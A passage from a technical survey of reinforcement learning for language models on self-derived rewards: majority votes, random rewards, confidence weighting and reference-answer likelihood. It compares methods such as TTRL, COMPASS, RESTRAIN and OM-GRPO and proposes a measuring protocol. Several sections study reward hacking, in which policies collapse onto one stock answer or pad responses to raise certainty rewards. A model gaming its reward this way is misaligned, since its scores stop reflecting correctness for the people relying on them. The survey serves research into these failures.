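Because models collapse at different times, He and colleagues use the timing to compare them. They define the *model collapse step* as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% in a majority-vote run. They aim to predict from this step how much a model would gain from training on true answers, without running that training.

An overall reward accuracy below 1% is an extreme threshold. Every problem with a correct majority has a reward accuracy of 100%, so fewer than 1% of problems can still have a correct majority. On nearly all the others, almost every rollout must receive the wrong reward. Accuracy has usually been falling for a long time by then, so the threshold is reached too late to be a useful signal to stop training.

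He et al. tested the collapse step, the training step at which a model collapses, on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training on DAPO's true answers. They report that the collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of untapped ability. Pass@k also fails on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

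The sample is only seven models, and their collapse steps form two clusters. With the settings that caused the fastest collapse, three models collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. A difference between the clusters could produce a strong correlation even if the indicator ranked models poorly within each cluster.

The seven fast runs took 662 steps in total, which He and colleagues estimate at 1.19 billion tokens. Training all seven models on true answers would take 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. The 1.19 billion figure assumes 32 problems per step. With their default of 64, training on true answers would take 2.8 times as many tokens as the fast runs.

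#### Does it need true answers?

He et al. list the indicator as requiring no true answers, but their formula uses reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without true answers. Finding the collapse step therefore requires an answer key, even though the training doesn't.

A small answer key would be enough. If the majority answer is correct on none of 300 randomly chosen problems, then with about 95% confidence it is correct on less than 1% of all problems. Some signs of collapse, such as the same final answer to unrelated questions, can be detected without a key. Near-total agreement among a policy's samples is more ambiguous, since the samples would also agree if the policy solved every problem.

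#### Differences between models

Qwen models generally lasted longer than Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Fine-tuning Llama on worked examples only delayed its collapse.

The kind of fine-tuning matters too. The base and general instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models both reached complete agreement by about step 180, but the version specialised in mathematics did not. Among the Llama models, the instruction-tuned version lasted longest.

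The smaller models unexpectedly took longer to collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model specialised in mathematics outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels. Whatever the cause, this complicates their use of the collapse step to measure how well a model's confidence matches correctness, because a larger model may have more knowledge and still sharpen faster.

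### Gains from random rewards

If wrong labels can improve test scores, as the set of 32 problems with wrong majorities suggests, an improvement is poor evidence that a reward identifies correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

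| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Starting policy's majority answers | 27.1 |
| Only the wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal chance | 21.4 |
| Presence of a boxed answer | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about correctness, yet it produced a gain 79% as large as the gain from majority votes. A study that compared majority voting only with the untrained model would have attributed all 27.1 points to the votes.

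The pattern did not hold for most other models. Training on wrong, random or format rewards usually left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently only on the Qwen ones.

Gains were also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when rewarded for matching the true answers and 10.2 when rewarded at random. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, every reward except true answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so 10.2 points is about three problems.

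### Why a random reward can raise accuracy

A reward assigned by coin toss is equally likely to go to correct and incorrect rollouts, so the average advantage is zero. The average update is also zero unless another part of the algorithm treats increases and decreases in probability differently. Researchers disagree about whether this asymmetry explains the gains, and about what the training brings out.

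#### Prior habits and clipping

GRPO often makes several updates from the same rollouts. To limit how far the policy moves, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the rollout. Call this ratio $\rho$. Once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$ or $1-\varepsilon$, *clipping* removes the incentive to move the probability further in that direction. With random rewards, the average push on the token is then

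$$\text{push}=\begin{cases}+\mu & \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is positive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give examples with $\varepsilon=0.2$. A token that starts at 0.5 is pulled back if it falls below 0.4 or rises above 0.6. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only possible push is upwards. The same is true of every token that starts above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 83%. Clipping can therefore sharpen a policy even when the reward is a coin toss.

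Shao and colleagues propose that training on random rewards brings out useful habits from pretraining. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although nothing executed the code. The model was right in 60.9% of those responses and 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have produced about half of the observed gain, raising overall accuracy to 59.5%.

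They also forced each response to begin with a sentence about using Python, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, but Egashira and colleagues found that it severely reduced other models' accuracy on sums. The effect of rewarding a habit depends on how well the model already uses it.

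The evidence for clipping is weaker. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards did not reproduce the rise in accuracy and code use over 650 steps. But of their further runs without clipping, with different random seeds, some improved and others got worse. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, while the revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation.

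#### Contamination

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, it completed none of the problems exactly.

In one study, researchers generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Because the answers often had many decimals, the reward gave partial credit for close ones. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverting the reward so that wrong answers scored higher quickly ruined accuracy.

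The usual starting score may also be too low. Researchers often test a base model with a chat template, a conversation format it did not see in pretraining. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started higher, and training on spurious rewards mostly brought it up to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to claims of better reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt, since prompting requires no training.

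However, random arithmetic problems are not only new to the model but also require long calculations, so habits that help with competition problems like those in MATH-500 may be useless there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone.

#### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive an upper limit on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping mainly lowers entropy, and lower entropy alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, including a 32-billion-parameter one, so contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot be the whole explanation.

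Their alternative is a model of how random rewards misjudge correct and incorrect rollouts, which Gupta and Joshi summarise as an explanation based on model strength. Strength could explain why some models tolerate random updates, but it is harder to see how strength alone would make those updates improve the model. The upper limit on clipping bias is also loose when some tokens have tiny probabilities, because it grows as the smallest probability shrinks.

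Other experiments also found gains outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on its other tasks, which suggests that the match between model and task matters more than the model's family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the problem. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was sharply different when the prompt had random tokens but no instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

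Those prompts contained no benchmark questions for the model to memorise during training, so it must have become better at using what it already knew, perhaps by following the instruction or its answer format more reliably.

The memorisation and clipping explanations overlap, since a memorised answer is a high-probability response that clipping could strengthen. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. For research on self-derived rewards, the cause matters less than the size of the effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can gain 20 points on MATH-500 without any information about correctness.

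### A measuring procedure

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a protocol for reporting results. Of the 46 policy-training studies they reviewed, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single random seed. The following procedure applies their recommendations to self-derived rewards.

#### Keep an answer key outside training

Researchers can measure the gap by withholding the true answers to a sample of the training problems from training and recording the true reward alongside the self-derived one throughout the run. At the start and end, they can measure how often incorrect rollouts receive the self-derived reward (false positives) and correct ones don't (false negatives). These rates need to come from the policy's current rollouts, because error rates from an earlier policy may no longer apply. For rewards without labels, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting reward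 accuracy as well as label accuracy.

These invented figures for 1,000 rollouts show why several measures are needed:

| Measure | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 400 | 350 |
| Correct rollouts that earn the reward | 360 | 340 |
| Incorrect rollouts that earn the reward | 90 | 600 |
| Average self-derived reward | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| True accuracy | 40% | 35% |
| Reward accuracy | 87% | 39% |
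| False-positive rate | 15% | 92% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 3% |
| Gap between correct and incorrect rollouts | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Accuracy has fallen by only five points, which could pass for noise, but the reward now barely distinguishes correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

It is best to calculate the gap for each problem separately and report how many gaps are negative. A pooled figure can be positive merely because the policy's rollouts agree with each other more on the problems it gets right. Problems where every rollout is correct, or every one is wrong, have no gap and are best counted separately.

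Evaluations should report pass@k alongside single-answer accuracy, because sharpening can raise one while lowering the other. They should also include results for both the final and the best checkpoint, since choosing the best one requires knowing the true answers. Entropy can't replace any of these measures, because it can fall whether accuracy is rising or falling.

#### Run baselines that know nothing about correctness

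Measuring the effect of a self-derived reward requires two control runs that train the same model, one with a random reward and one with a reward for format alone, using the same prompts, clipping and number of steps. Only improvement beyond the better control can be attributed to the self-derived reward. A third run, trained on true answers, shows how much improvement was available. The comparison also needs the untrained model's scores with and without the chat template, and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

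The comparison should be repeated with several random seeds and at least one model from another family. It should also include a benchmark published after the model's training data ends, and a check for contamination in older benchmarks by giving the model truncated problems, as Wu and colleagues did.

#### Break the results down

Evaluations should report how many problems the policy learned and how many it lost, along with the average, and should group the results by question type. In one audio task that Gupta and Joshi cite, about two-thirds of the gain came from a single phoneme template (phonemes are the distinct sounds of speech), which was not visible in the overall score.

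## Repairs that use no outside evidence

Researchers have proposed many changes to training on self-derived rewards that need no answer key. Some change how votes become a reward, and others change where the votes come from or what the policy learns from the result. These repairs often raise scores and delay collapse. But each can correct a wrong consensus only by assuming something about how correct answers differ from wrong ones, and that assumption cannot be confirmed from the models' outputs.

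### The symmetry argument

Suppose a policy gives answer A to a question in 60% of rollouts and answer B in 40%, and A is correct. On another question it produces the same percentages and token probabilities, but B is correct. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences, however elaborate, has identical inputs for both questions, so it picks the same answer for both and is right on one and wrong on the other.

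Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive what this means for training. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the policy's probability of the correct one. In each step the policy produces an odd number $K$ of rollouts, of which $C$ are correct. With a majority-vote reward, GRPO advantages, and no clipping or KL penalty, $p$ changes at the expected rate

$$\dot p=\eta\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb E\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac K2\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

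where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ reverses the sign of this rate and leaves its size unchanged. With three rollouts, for example, the expectation is +0.068 at $p=0.6$ and −0.068 at $p=0.4$. A wrong answer at 60% therefore gains probability exactly as fast as a correct answer at 60%.

The argument doesn't rule out the gains described earlier, which come from majority answers that are usually right or from training on other questions. But a repair can identify wrong majority answers only by using a pattern that is more common among correct answers, and testing that pattern requires answers known to be correct.

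### Votes weighted by confidence

One such pattern is that correct responses may be more confident. COMPASS, a method from Tang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, uses it to weight the votes. At each token, the program computes the lead $d_t$ of the most likely token's probability over the second most likely token's. A response's weight depends on how steady this lead is:

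$$c(y)=e^{-\operatorname{std}_t(d_t)}$$

The answer with the largest total weight becomes the pseudo-label. On one competition problem, the correct answer, 204, and a wrong answer, 36, each had three votes. Their total weights were 2.455 and 2.414, so the weighted vote chose 204.

The weights in this example are too similar to do much more than break ties. They range from 0.788 to 0.840, so an answer can't overtake another unless it has at least 94% as many votes. The most confident response gave a third answer, 54, which was also wrong.

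COMPASS also multiplies the reward by a credibility score, the highest weight among the pseudo-label's supporters divided by the highest weight among all responses. In the example this is 0.824/0.840, or 0.98. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a factor that applies to the whole group, so the score has an effect only because COMPASS adds a second reward, for the reasoning:

$$R_{\text{path}}=\sum_t w_t\,d_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{h_t}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

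Here $h_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, so a decisive choice counts for more where the model is uncertain. But a token split evenly between two options counts only twice as much as a completely certain one, so padding can still raise the score, as it does with other certainty rewards. Ten evenly split tokens score 0, and adding 90 certain tokens raises the score to 0.82.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, COMPASS scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 15.8% and 26.1% for TTRL. The AIME difference is less than one problem out of 30. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, COMPASS did worse than TTRL on AIME (3.5% against 6.7%). Tang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in such a weak model reflects confusion, which the path reward reinforces. When they removed the components one at a time, removing the confidence-weighted vote affected the AIME score most.

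*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, which weights votes by confidence at each reasoning step. It then divides the rollouts into subgroups, balancing reasoning quality against variety, and selects a separate pseudo-label for each subgroup. This can preserve a correct minority answer, because a minority answer is more likely to win in a small subgroup than in a single vote over all the rollouts, but it can preserve a wrong one for the same reason.

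Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. Lin and colleagues found that, across four sets of mathematics problems, SCOPE averaged 29.6% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 24.1% for TTRL, but scored slightly below TTRL with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (42.0% against 42.3%).

*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes DistriTTRL, which sorts rollouts into a confident group and an unconfident group by fitting two bell curves to their confidence scores. The method relies on the assumption that the confident group is mostly correct. It first takes a vote among the unconfident rollouts and removes the winning answer from the confident group. It then takes a vote among the remaining confident rollouts to choose the pseudo-label. The method also reduces the advantages on problems where the rollouts give very few distinct answers, whether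 or not those answers are correct.

DistriTTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from TTRL's 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC, and from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. Training on the true answers to the same test problems raised it to 82.6% and 62.7%. Some of that difference is memorisation, but the rest reflects information that the weighted votes lacked.

All three methods fail on a question where a misconception makes the model more confident in wrong responses than in right ones. Weighting then strengthens the wrong answer and could overturn a correct majority.

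### Learning less from doubtful votes

Instead of choosing a better pseudo-label, a training program can spread its trust over several answers. RESTRAIN, from Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, computes the GRPO loss once for each distinct answer $a_j$, as though that answer were correct, and combines the results:

$$\mathcal L(x)=u_x\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}(x,a_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}$$

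Here $f_j$ is the share of rollouts that give $a_j$, and $g$ is a bell curve that weights larger shares more heavily. The factor $u_x$ is the same curve applied to the size of the starting policy's majority on the problem, and it stays fixed during training.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, four gave the same wrong answer, three were correct and one gave another wrong answer. A majority vote gives them advantages of +1, −1 and −1 respectively. With a bell curve centred on full agreement and the width of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues chose, the combined advantages are +0.13, −0.08 and −0.30. RESTRAIN therefore pushes much less hard but still favours the wrong majority answer over the correct one.

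If the most common answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, RESTRAIN instead sets every reward to zero and subtracts 1 from every advantage, which makes all the sampled responses less likely. Yu and colleagues describe the method as penalising overconfident rollouts, but this penalty applies to problems where the vote is weak. It does not apply to a wrong answer with 15 of 16 votes, and if the starting policy's vote was similar, the problem also receives one of the largest weights $u_x$. The method relies on larger majorities being correct more often, which Yu and colleagues found to be true on average in their data.

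They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| RESTRAIN without weighting over answers | 37.5% |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty for weak votes | 42.1% |
| RESTRAIN without problem weights | 47.7% |
| True answers | 51.4% |

Training collapsed without weighting over answers, and it collapsed even sooner when every answer had equal weight. The method therefore depends on the relation between votes and correctness. RESTRAIN's average score is close to that of training with true answers, partly because RESTRAIN did better on two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training with true answers.

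#### Acting before the vote settles

TTRL-Guard, from Lin and colleagues, uses the history of each problem's votes to act within what they call the extinction window. It tracks two numbers: the flip rate, here the share of the last five steps in which the problem's pseudo-label changed, and the match rate, the share of rollouts that give the leading answer. Three interventions use them:

- **Reward scaling** multiplies a problem's reward by 1 minus half its flip rate. It reduces the reward by a further 30% if the leading answer has more than 60% of the votes while the flip rate is still above 0.3, and by 15% if one answer has dominated from the start.
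- **Minority rewards** apply when the flip rate is above 0.3. Any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a small positive reward in a second loss, which makes up at most 30% of the total.
- **Skipped updates** apply to problems whose votes were once unstable but now average more than 50% for the leading answer. The program skips each such problem with a probability of 70%, up to a quarter of the problems per step.

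Anyone reimplementing the scaling needs to apply it to the loss, as Lin and colleagues do in their final formula, because GRPO's normalisation would otherwise cancel it.

On MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of problems that got worse, including milder declines, fell from 60.2% under TTRL to 28.0% under TTRL-Guard. The share that stayed reliably correct rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. But the share that was wrong throughout only fell from 36.4% to 35.2%, and the share that was newly learned only rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. TTRL-Guard preserved correct answers the model already had and rarely replaced a wrong consensus.

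The full method averaged 29.2% accuracy over four sets of problems, compared with 24.1% for TTRL. Used alone, reward scaling reached 27.1%, minority rewards 27.6% and skipped updates 26.8%, so no single part accounts for the whole gain. Skipping updates also saves computation, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the full method took 29% less time per step than TTRL.

TTRL-Guard assumes that when a pseudo-label keeps changing, the correct answer is still getting a competitive share of the votes, and that the answer which then becomes the stable majority is often wrong. But the votes would look the same if the correct answer were overtaking a wrong one. In that case, the minority reward would help preserve the wrong answer, and skipping would slow the shift to the correct one. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and they warn that its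 settings may need tuning for each dataset. Tuning them for accuracy requires an answer key, even if the training doesn't.

### Hiding the final answer from the update

A policy trained on majority-vote rewards can also collapse by learning to write a popular answer without changing its reasoning, as in the run from *Don't Peek at the Answer* where nearly all rollouts ended with the answer 1. The paper's repair, OM-GRPO, keeps the reward for agreement but stops the policy from learning directly from the answer tokens.

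Suppose that each answer $k$ is a single token, and that the model adds a fixed number $b_k$ to that token's score whatever the question. One GRPO step changes $b_k$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac1G\sum_{i:\,\operatorname{ans}(y_i)=k}A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ among $G$. If four of eight rollouts give the majority answer and each has an advantage of +1, the sum divided by eight is 0.5. Because $b_k$ is shared, the answer then becomes more likely on every question, including those where it had few votes. It wins more votes and rises again.

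OM-GRPO excludes the tokens inside the final answer's box from both the reward term and the KL penalty in the loss. The update still reinforces the reasoning that led to a popular answer, but it no longer directly raises the probability of the answer tokens.

The method also uses a larger vote and a softer reward. For every ordered pair of rollouts, the model receives both pieces of reasoning and generates a short final answer. With eight rollouts, this adds 56 answers to the original eight. Each rollout's reward is its answer's share of all 64, plus 1 for a valid format. Sampling 64 full rollouts instead took 3.6 times as long and gave a slightly lower average score (34.4% against 35.2% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base).

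The most informative ablation varied how much of the reward signal reached the answer tokens. Training was stable at 0% and 25%, but accuracy gradually declined at 50% and soon collapsed at 75%. This is strong evidence that direct updates to the answer tokens drove the collapse in these runs. Over nine tests with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, OM-GRPO averaged 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for the best majority-voting checkpoint and 35.6% for training with true answers. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored only 0.3 points higher than majority voting.

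The mask doesn't change which answers get higher rewards. If most rollouts make the same mistake, the policy still learns to repeat the reasoning behind it. A policy could also state a stock answer in its reasoning, just before the box, where the mask would not cover it. The researchers found no sign of this kind of collapse in the reasoning. OM-GRPO therefore relies on two assumptions. The first is that reasoning which leads to popular answers is usually sound, and the second is that better reasoning is easier for a policy to learn than writing the same conclusion everywhere.

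### A second view of the question

Co-rewarding takes the pseudo-label from a different view of the same problem. In the version that *Don't Peek at the Answer* uses as a baseline, the program paraphrases each question and samples rollouts for both wordings. The majority answer to each wording becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An error caused by one wording then earns a reward only if it is the majority answer to the other wording.

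Another version takes the votes from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The copy's parameters can be a moving average,

$$\theta_{\text{copy}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{copy}}+(1-m)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the policy's current parameters. If $m=0.99$, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the policy. The policy can't change its own pseudo-labels quickly, which slows the feedback loop. But the copy starts with the same misconceptions and eventually absorbs any new ones.

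The evidence for Co-rewarding is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that it averaged 35.3% over six tests, compared with 33.0% for majority voting. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the paraphrase version beat majority voting by 2.1 points with Qwen3-1.7B-Base but was slightly behind with the two other models. In tests by Yang, Bian and colleagues, the slow-copy version beat TTRL on two models and lost on two. A paraphrase can correct an error only if the error depends on the wording, and a model that has learned a myth will probably repeat it however the question is phrased.

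### Several models voting together

Separate models are more likely than two wordings to make different mistakes. RLER, from Tan and colleagues, trains two policies by default, with eight rollouts from each. It averages the two sets of vote shares to get a joint share $\bar p_a$ for each answer $a$, and the answer with the largest share becomes the joint majority $m$. A rollout with answer $a_i$ earns

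$$r_i=(1-\alpha)\,\bar p_{a_i}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[a_i=m]$$

where $\alpha$ measures confidence in the joint majority. To compute it, the program multiplies each answer's share within each policy by the average token probability of the responses that give it, after rescaling those averages within the batch. It then rescales the products to sum to 1 and averages them across the policies. The result for $m$ is $\alpha$.

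For example, suppose one policy gives a wrong answer five times and the correct answer three times. The other gives the same wrong answer twice, the correct one five times and a third answer once. The first policy alone would have trained on the wrong answer, but the correct one wins the joint vote by eight to seven. With $\alpha=0.5$, each correct rollout earns 0.75, each rollout with the shared wrong answer earns 0.22, and the one with the third answer earns 0.03.

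RLER then limits how many rollouts enter the update. With a budget of eight per answer, it keeps at most $8\alpha$ rollouts that give the joint majority answer. For any other answer, it keeps at most $8(1 - s)$, where $s$ is that answer's confidence-weighted share. A low-confidence majority therefore loses influence, and rarer answers stay in. Each policy trains on its own subset of the questions, using rollouts from both policies, which helps keep the two different. After training, RLER merges their parameters into a single model.

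Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLER on DAPO. Its average accuracy over six tests was 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for Co-rewarding, the best single-policy method (a relative gain of 6.2%), and 38.9% for training on true answers (a relative shortfall of 3.6%). The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8% before training to 52.8%, so RLER still lost some correct answers.

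Removing the joint vote lowered accuracy more than any other ablation. In another ablation, on problems where the joint majority was wrong, using all 16 rollouts gave an average reward error of 65.5%, and RLER's selection reduced it to 50.5%. Discarding every majority rollout would have reduced the error to 8.7%, but on problems where the majority was right, it would have discarded every correct rollout. RLER would need to know which majorities are wrong to discard rollouts only on those problems.

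Co-RL separates the models further, since each one earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer and has no vote in its own pseudo-label. For two models with equal learning rates and questions with two possible answers, Yang, Bian and colleagues prove that both models converge to the correct answer if

$$p_A+p_B>1$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their initial probabilities of giving it. If the sum is less than 1, both converge to the wrong answer. RLER's joint vote has the same dividing line when each model contributes the same number of rollouts and there are enough of them.

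To illustrate the benefit, they imagine two models that give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions, and 0.2 and 0.9 on the rest. If trained separately, each model would end up right on half the questions. If trained together, both would end up right on all of them, because their probabilities for the correct answer always add up to 1.1, which is more than 1. But if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, they add up to only 0.9. Training separately would still leave each model right on half the questions, while training together would leave both wrong on all of them.

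The models must therefore make different errors, but that alone is not sufficient. When only one model favours the correct answer, it must favour that answer more strongly than the other model favours the wrong one. This is again an assumption about confidence, now across models.

In practice, the differences between models helped. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems for pairs from different families, compared with 19% to 25% for identical pairs. At the end of training, the two models' majority answers agreed on 79.8% of problems for same-family pairs, 68.4% for different-family pairs, and 60.4% for different-family pairs in which one model also trained on paraphrased questions. Different-family pairs with paraphrasing averaged 49.8% over four models and seven tests, compared with 47.9% for TTRL. Across twelve runs, lower agreement was associated with larger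 gains.

RLER can't easily use such varied pairs, because merging parameters requires models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often choose the same wrong option. When they do, adding voters makes the wrong consensus look more reliable.

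## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of a trusted reference answer

A trusted answer can show that a consensus is wrong, which votes and confidence scores cannot do. Reference-likelihood rewards use a trusted answer without needing a program to recognise it in other forms. The score still comes from the policy's own probabilities, so some proxy misalignment remains, mostly where answers are long or have several correct wordings.

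### An exact-match reward without sampling an answer

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, cuts off each rollout before the final answer, appends the reference answer and scores it with a single run of the model. The reference is not in the policy's context during reasoning, so the policy can't copy it. A tokeniser may merge the last bracket of the answer tag with neighbouring characters, so the program cuts just before that bracket. Cutting at the visible end of the tag made training unstable.

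When only one string is correct, this reward has the same average as exact-match checking. With reasoning $z$ and final answer $y$, an exact-match checker's average reward is

$$J=\mathbb E_z\left[\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1[y=a^*]\right]=\mathbb E_z\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The indicator is zero for every answer except $a^*$, so only one term of the sum remains, and that term is VeriFree's reward. Writing the average as a sum over $z$ and applying the product rule gives the gradient:

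$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_z\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The part with $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The other part is supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by the answer's probability given that reasoning.

The likelihood reward also has lower variance than the exact-match reward. Suppose half of a policy's rollouts give the reference answer a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The exact-match reward is 1 on 60% of rollouts and has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The likelihood reward is 0.8 or 0.4 and has a variance of 0.04. The other 0.20 comes from randomly sampling a final answer after the reasoning, which adds no information about the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this sampling step never increases the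 variance of the gradient estimate. Their result assumes a single correct string, so it doesn't cover a checker that accepts both 1/2 and 0.5.

They trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model judged correctness during training. For the smallest model, the two methods scored about the same (46.9% and 47.0%).

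During the largest run, the average probability of the reference answers correlated with test accuracy at 0.82. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But probability and accuracy were both rising during the run, and almost any two measures of progress would correlate in that case.

### What the variants do with one unlikely token

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the reference answer's $t$-th token, given the question, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens. Suppose the answer is "x = 7", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01.

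| Reward | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product (VeriFree) | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.008 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR, before its baseline) | $\frac1m\sum_t p_t$ | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t\log p_t$ | −4.8 |

Of the three, only the product equals the probability that the model gives this answer, which is less than 1%. The mean is fairly high because the model is sure of "x" and "=", even though it would almost certainly write a different number.

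These differences change what the policy learns. Raising the probability of "7" from 0.01 to 0.11 adds 0.081 to the product, 0.033 to the mean and 2.4 to the log-probability. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds the same amounts to the product and the mean, but only 0.18 to the log-probability. The log-probability therefore puts far more weight on reference answers to which the model assigns very low probability. Raising the probability of "x" by 0.1 adds as much to the mean as raising that of "7" by 0.1, but it adds almost nothing to the product while "7" remains at 0.01.

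RLPR, the method of Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, uses the mean because one unlikely synonym can ruin the product. To remove credit for tokens that are easy to predict anyway, it subtracts a baseline:

$$\hat r(z)=\operatorname{clip}\big(r(z)-r_0,\,0,\,1\big)$$

Here $r(z)$ is the mean token probability after the reasoning, and $r_0$ is the same mean with no reasoning. Subtracting $r_0$ has no effect by itself, because $r_0$ is the same for every rollout on a given question and cancels when rollouts are compared within a group. The clipping does have an effect, because it gives zero reward to any reasoning that leaves the reference answer less likely than no reasoning would. If $r_0$ is 0.5, rollouts with $r(z)$ of 0.3 and 0.4 both get zero, so the reward no longer favors the less harmful one.

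#### Supervised training after bad reasoning

Log-probability rewards also change the supervised part of the gradient. The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ is now the derivative of the reward itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with seven apples when the reference answer is 6. A log-probability method trains the model to write "6" after this reasoning with weight 1. VeriFree weights the same update by the probability of "6" after this reasoning, which might be 0.02.

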